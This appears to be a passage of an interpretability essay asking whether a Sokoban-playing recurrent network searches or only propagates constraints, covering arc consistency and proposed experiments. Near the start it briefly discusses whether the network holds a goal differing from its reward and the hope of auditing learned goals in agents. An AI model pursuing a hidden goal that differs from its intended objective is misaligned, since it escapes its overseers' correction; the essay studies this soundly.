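The mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two points and the maze network doesn't have to choose between routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because its method can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network is a better candidate, since it learned from reward, acts in a game and has to choose between routes. Both networks spread positive values from ends and negative values from dead ends, so the case for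 calling the Sokoban network an optimizer has to rest on how it chooses between routes.

The way the DRC chooses a plan doesn't fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer very well. They require a system to search for options that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The DRC's preference for short routes is only a by-product of the speed of its kernels. The aim of getting boxes onto targets is closer to being explicit, because some channels mark the targets and the encoder starts routes there. But no one has found the network scoring a whole plan against this aim.

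A second commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that consistently picks the option that scores highest on one fixed measure. The experiment with the 13-square and 7-square routes supports this doubt, because the network's choice reversed even though the two routes were worth the same in both cases.

The missing penalty per step could mean that the network has a goal that differs from the reward, as the FAR.AI researchers interpret it, or just that it pursues the reward imperfectly. Any imperfect player loses points somewhere, so a different goal is the better explanation only if the player pursues it consistently. The network does mostly favor the route that connects first, so the FAR.AI interpretation isn't unreasonable. But on ordinary levels a preference for short routes would almost always lead to the same choice, so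 ordinary play rarely shows which interpretation is right.

This matters because Taufeeque and colleagues want to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, and the 2025 paper raises the hope of finding, auditing and correcting the goals of language model agents that search internally. In the Sokoban network, the activations show which squares the routes cross and which route is winning, but not that the network prefers the route that connects first. The researchers learned that from the speed of the kernels and a specially constructed experiment, and an auditor who looked only for a stored goal would have missed it.

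## Local constraint propagation as the rival account

Much of the behavior described so far also fits constraint propagation, which solves a puzzle by ruling out impossible options. If a DRC only propagates constraints, two segments join because the squares between them become consistent with their neighbors, and the network never compares plans.

### Labeling lines and deleting values

Constraint propagation comes from early work on computer vision. Mackworth and Freuder (1993), in *The complexity of constraint satisfaction revisited*, recall programs from around 1970 that interpreted line drawings of solid objects. Each line stands for an edge, and a drawing makes sense only if each line has the same interpretation at both ends. Searching all combinations of interpretations took far too long. David Waltz's program listed the possible labels for each junction of lines and deleted any label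 without a match at a neighboring junction. A deletion could leave another label without a match, so the program continued until nothing changed.

Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, turned this into a general method. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each (its domain), and rules about which values can occur together. The basic step, REVISE, takes two variables $i$ and $j$ and keeps only those values of $i$ that have a partner in the domain of $j$:

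$$D_i \leftarrow \{x \in D_i : \text{some } y \in D_j \text{ satisfies } P_{ij}(x,y)\}.$$

Here $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the two domains, and $P_{ij}$ is the rule that links the variables. Once REVISE can't delete anything more, the problem is arc consistent. The simplest algorithm, AC-1, applies REVISE to every linked pair in turn and repeats until a full pass changes nothing. This resembles a DRC, which applies the same filters everywhere on the board at every tick. Mackworth and Freuder note that AC-1 is well suited to parallel computation and that researchers have proposed versions of it for neural networks.

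REVISE deletes a value only if it can't be part of any solution, so the program never has to take a deletion back. But it may run out of deletions before it has solved the problem, because arc consistency is necessary for a solution but not always sufficient. It is sufficient if the links between variables contain no loops, which is much the same reason that FAR.AI's maze network could find paths by filling dead ends. Sokoban boards have open areas, which contain many loops.

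Backtracking, a form of search, assigns values to variables one at a time. When an assignment breaks a rule, it returns to the most recent variable with an untried value and tries that value. Mackworth points out that backtracking can run into the same failure many times. He proposed alternating it with constraint propagation, so that a program deletes the values it can rule out, splits the remaining problem into cases, and deletes again within each case. Constraint solvers commonly work this way today, so evidence that a system propagates constraints is not evidence against search.

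### A push direction for every square

A Sokoban plan fits this format if every square is a variable whose value is the direction of the next push, or "never". If a square's value is "right", for example, the square to its right must either be a target or have its own push direction. The table lists the rules and the parts of the FAR.AI network that would enforce them.

| Rule | Part of the network that would enforce it |
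|---|---|
| Routes begin at boxes and end at targets | Encoder filters that place the first marks near boxes and targets |
| A pushed box lands on a target or on a square with another push | Forward extension kernels, straight and turning |
| A square with a push has a box on it or receives one from a neighboring square | Backward extension kernels, straight and turning |
| No push goes into a wall | Negative signals from the encoder and other channels |
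| Each square has only one next push | Winner-takes-all inhibition between short-term channels |
| The agent can get behind the box for each push | Not traced |
| Each target receives only one box | Not traced |

The long-term channels can hold a second push for the same square because the one-direction rule covers only the next push.

Arc consistency starts with every value possible and only removes values, while the network starts with a few marks, adds more, and later removes some of them. The network's rules are also soft. A kernel adds support for a mark but doesn't require it, so strong support from one side can outweigh a broken rule on the other. Constraint researchers study soft rules too, by giving each broken rule a penalty and looking for the arrangement with the lowest total. Such a method can rank one legal plan above another, which arc consistency can't do.

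### Forced conclusions and guesses

A two-by-two block of squares shows where pure propagation stops. The top row is A and B, and the bottom row is C and D. A box stands on A, its target is D, and boxes can't leave the block. The example leaves out the agent.

| Square | Possible values after propagation | After a guess of "down" at A | With a wall at C and no guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (box) | right, down | down | right |
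| B | down, never | never | down |
| C | right, never | right | wall |
| D (target) | never | never | never |

In the second column, every value has a partner. "Right" at A works if B is "down", and "down" at A works if C is "right". REVISE therefore deletes nothing and leaves both of the puzzle's solutions open. A guess at A determines the other squares. If C is a wall, "down" at A has no partner, so REVISE deletes it and no guess is needed.

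The FAR.AI network does not stop at the second column. In the handmade level with two equally good routes, it chose "down" although no rule required it. It must therefore do something that arc consistency does not, but it chose because of a bias in its weights, not by comparing where the two routes lead.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, which may be partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. For them, a system that searches differs from others in that it explicitly represents competing plans and selects among them. They doubted that their network searches in this sense, partly because they had failed to find a value for each plan with a probe, but they considered the rest of their evidence compatible with search. They also could not rule out multi-step heuristics, which are roughly rules of thumb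 that take several steps to apply but don't compare plans.

The 2025 analysis found competing routes and a mechanism that selects one, so the evidence now covers more of the definition than it did in 2024. Evaluation is still in dispute, meaning whether anything about a route's outcome determines which one is selected.

That the network computes locally doesn't settle the matter, because a grid of squares can find a shortest path without any square looking beyond its neighbors. C. Y. Lee published a method of this kind in 1961 for routing connections. It writes 0 on the start square, 1 on the open squares next to it, 2 on the unnumbered squares next to those, and so on until the wave reaches the goal. Stepping from the goal to ever lower numbers then gives a shortest path. The same numbers come from repeating one local rule at every open square except the start,

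$$n(x) = 1 + \min_{y \text{ next to } x} n(y),$$

where $n$ is 0 at the start square and begins as infinity everywhere else. This is breadth-first search, and it is also a set of local constraints that the squares eventually satisfy. Lee's numbers measure distance, so the path they give is guaranteed to be shortest. The path channels of the DRC have a similar wave but no such count.

### What each account predicts

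The table compares strict versions of the two accounts. "Propagation" draws only forced conclusions. "Search" makes tentative choices, evaluates routes by the reward they would bring, and can reverse a choice.

| Reported result | Under propagation | Under search | Which account it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes grow by a few squares per step | Expected | Expected if the search extends everything at once | Neither |
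| A route hits a wall and another branch replaces it | Only the removal of the blocked branch expected | Expected | Search |
| Two boxes share a target and one gets a new target | Expected if one box has no alternative | Expected | Neither |
| Longer corridors need more thinking steps | Expected | Expected | Neither |
| A 13-square route beats a 7-square route | Not expected, since both are legal | Not expected, since the shorter one loses fewer points | Neither |
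| A DRC without pool-and-inject ends up playing as well | Expected | Expected unless the search needs a board-wide signal | Propagation, slightly |
| Plans form with no agent on the board, and some vanish | Depends on the rules about the agent | Forming expected, vanishing not | Unclear |
| Plans form for five or six boxes | Expected | Expected | Neither |
| Irrelevant details change the plan | Not expected | Expected only between equally good plans | Neither |

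**Reversal at a wall.** In the 20x20 level with three decision squares, the segment from the target could continue straight or turn at the first of them, D1. Strict propagation would have kept both options until the wall ruled one out. In the network, the straight option suppressed the turn until the wall's negative signal weakened it. This is a tentative choice followed by a reversal, so it is the best evidence for search in the table. But the network seems to reverse without any record that it made a choice. A backtracking program stores the values it has not yet tried, whereas the DRC's turn kernels support the turn throughout, and the turn takes over once the straight option is weak enough.

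**Target conflicts.** In one of the levels by Bush and colleagues, the upper-left box can reach only the leftmost target, but the network first plans to push the lower-left box there too. Propagation can resolve this conflict without guessing. The upper-left box has only one possible route, so its last push onto the target is certain. If each target can receive only one box, the lower-left box's last push onto that target is ruled out, then the push before it, and so on back to a square where that box can go another way. A 3x3 filter centered on the target could enforce this one-box rule, because it covers all four squares from which a box can arrive. Nobody has reported finding such a filter.

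**Corridor levels.** In these levels, the tempting first push closes a corridor that the agent has to use. Bush and colleagues present the effect of corridor length as behavioral evidence of search, but a chain of forced conclusions leads to the right move:

1. The agent can push the far box only if it walks through the corridor.
2. It therefore has to step on every corridor square, including the entrance.
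3. The nearer box must not be standing on the entrance at that time.
4. The agent has to push that box somewhere else first.

Each conclusion depends on the one before, so a longer corridor takes longer even if every square computes in parallel. This is a general feature of arc consistency. Mackworth and Freuder report a theoretical result that parallel computers probably can't speed it up dramatically in the general case.

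Neither strict account easily explains the result with the 13-square and 7-square routes. Pure propagation provides no basis for choosing between two legal routes, and Lee's method or any other search that counts steps would choose the shorter one. Soft rules explain the result better because the choice then depends on how much support each route has collected, and the researchers had written most of both routes into the memory beforehand.

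A smaller 2024 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues also points to soft rules. They used the box probe to steer a box along a particular path across an almost empty level for four steps. The agent followed, but when they stopped editing at the fifth step, the network switched to a simpler path with fewer turns. Legality alone doesn't explain the switch, because the first path was legal too, so the network must prefer some legal plans to others. A search that penalizes steps would produce this preference, and so would turn kernels that are weaker than straight kernels. However, the edits changed only one square at a time, so the network may never have stored the whole imposed path.

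Pool-and-inject is the only part of a DRC's recurrent core that isn't local. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues treated it as weak evidence against heuristics limited by the reach of the filters, presumably because it carries information across the board at once, so the network wouldn't need extra thinking steps just to let distant information arrive. The evidence is indeed weak, because a route still has to grow between neighboring squares. The one use of pooling that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in 2025 comes only after the network has chosen its move.

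Bush and colleagues reasoned that a network that searches for ways to connect boxes to targets should do so on any board that has both. Their network still formed plans after they removed the agent, which fits this reasoning. But the result doesn't distinguish search from local constraint propagation, because local filters also work the same way with or without an agent.

Some of these plans disappear after many steps. A search that had found a complete solution would have no reason to discard it while the board stays the same. Propagation could explain the loss through the rule that the agent must be able to get behind the box, which every push breaks when there is no agent on the board. If the network applies this rule slowly, through the agent's routes, the box routes could form first and disappear once the rule takes effect. Alternatively, the network may just drift, because it rarely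 saw a board stay unchanged for so long in training. The agent channels could show which explanation is right, but neither group has reported looking at them on such boards.

Bush and colleagues regard the network's plans for levels with extra boxes (three levels with five boxes and two with six) as further evidence that it searches for connections between boxes and targets. But a filter that extends whatever routes are present is also not limited to a fixed number of them. Guez and colleagues had already found that a DRC could solve levels with extra boxes, so the new finding is that the network uses the same kind of plan to solve them.

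A one-square change in the agent's position can change the chosen route, and Taufeeque and colleagues write that these route changes do not correspond to the optimal plan. A search with accurate values would switch only between equally good plans. Forced conclusions should not depend on the agent's exact position either, unless the change makes some push possible or impossible. Close competition between soft supports is the likely explanation, as it is for the long-route result.

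The network makes choices that the constraints don't force, so strict propagation fails. Strict search also fails, because reward doesn't reliably determine those choices. Propagation with soft rules and a built-in way of breaking ties fits most of the table, but it is also the most flexible of the three accounts. With suitable weights it could explain nearly any outcome, so it needs tests that could show it is wrong.

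### Experiments that could separate the accounts

**Conflicts among three boxes.** The two target conflicts that Bush and colleagues explain in most detail each involve a box with only one possible target, which makes the other box's target a forced conclusion. A harder conflict needs three boxes:

| Box | Targets it can reach |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 |
| Second | 1, 2 |
| Third | 1, 2, 3 |

The third box has to go to target 3, because the first two need targets 1 and 2 between them. Arc consistency can't establish this. If the third box takes target 1, the first box can still take target 2, and so can the second. REVISE therefore finds a partner in each comparison, even though the two boxes can't both take target 2. Mackworth calls this kind of failure path inconsistency, and detecting it requires checking three variables together. Backtracking finds it by trying target 1 for the third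 box and running into the conflict.

A useful test would place the third box close to target 1, so that the network starts with the wrong plan, and compare these levels with similar ones in which two boxes conflict. A network that propagates only pairwise conflicts should do much worse on the three-box levels, or solve them only after shuffling boxes between targets. Neither group has reported such a test. Ordinary levels probably contain some of these conflicts, but we can't tell from the networks' success rates how often they occur or how the networks resolve them.

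A decoy target seems easy to reach from a nearby box but is not, for example because something blocks the route just before the end. Each test level would have a decoy and a real target further away. Under both accounts the network could first plan a route to the decoy and then drop it, so the test should measure how long the switch takes. If the signal that the route fails spreads back square by square, the plan at the box's square should change later when the blocked stretch is longer. A search that returns straight to its last choice would switch after the same delay at any length, and pool-and-inject might be able to carry the signal it needs. A constant delay would be strong evidence for search, while a growing delay would be weaker evidence for propagation, because a search built from small filters might also have to send its results back square by square.

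The published experiments come close to this but don't separate the accounts. The level with three decision squares exists in several sizes, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how the delay varies with distance. The corridor levels vary the distance and contain a tempting target, but the box can reach that target. The delay in these levels also includes the time the agent's route takes to grow through the corridor.

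Propagation could produce a ring of pushes that leads nowhere, like the closed ring of arrows in the path-finding example, but search could not. Suppose eight squares surround a wall, and on each pass every square copies the activation of the square before it, multiplied by the constant $r$ from the fading-routes example. After eight passes, each activation has gone around the ring once and been multiplied by $r^8$.

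| Value of $r$ | Activation after one trip around the ring, from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 1.19 | 4.02 |

A closed ring of pushes dies out if $r$ is below 1 and sustains itself if $r$ is above 1. The weakness that keeps the trained network from planning very long routes may therefore also protect it from false ones, since a mark with no box or target behind it fades. On the 40x40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop after the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4. If that loop was a closed ring of pushes, it is the kind of mistake we would expect from propagation.

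The direct test is to write a ring into the hidden state of the original network and of versions with stronger weights, then let them run. If the ring lasts in the original network, that would be strong evidence that neighboring marks support each other without any check for a box or a target. If it lasts only with stronger weights, the result would support the explanation above but would not rule out a search in the original network. Taufeeque and colleagues have already used this method to write partial routes into the starting memory for the experiment on long and short routes, but they report no experiment with rings.

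A program could apply the rules for squares to the 50,000 medium validation levels and record which ones it solves without guessing. If the network is mainly a propagation system, its failures should be mostly among the levels that the program can't solve this way, and the levels that it solves only with thinking steps should have the longest chains of deletions. The 2024 comparison with A* was a similar test, but it measured difficulty by the number of positions that a search examines. Neither group has reported the equivalent for constraint propagation. The program would also need rules for the order of pushes, because a map of next pushes can satisfy every rule in the list and still not let the agent finish the level.
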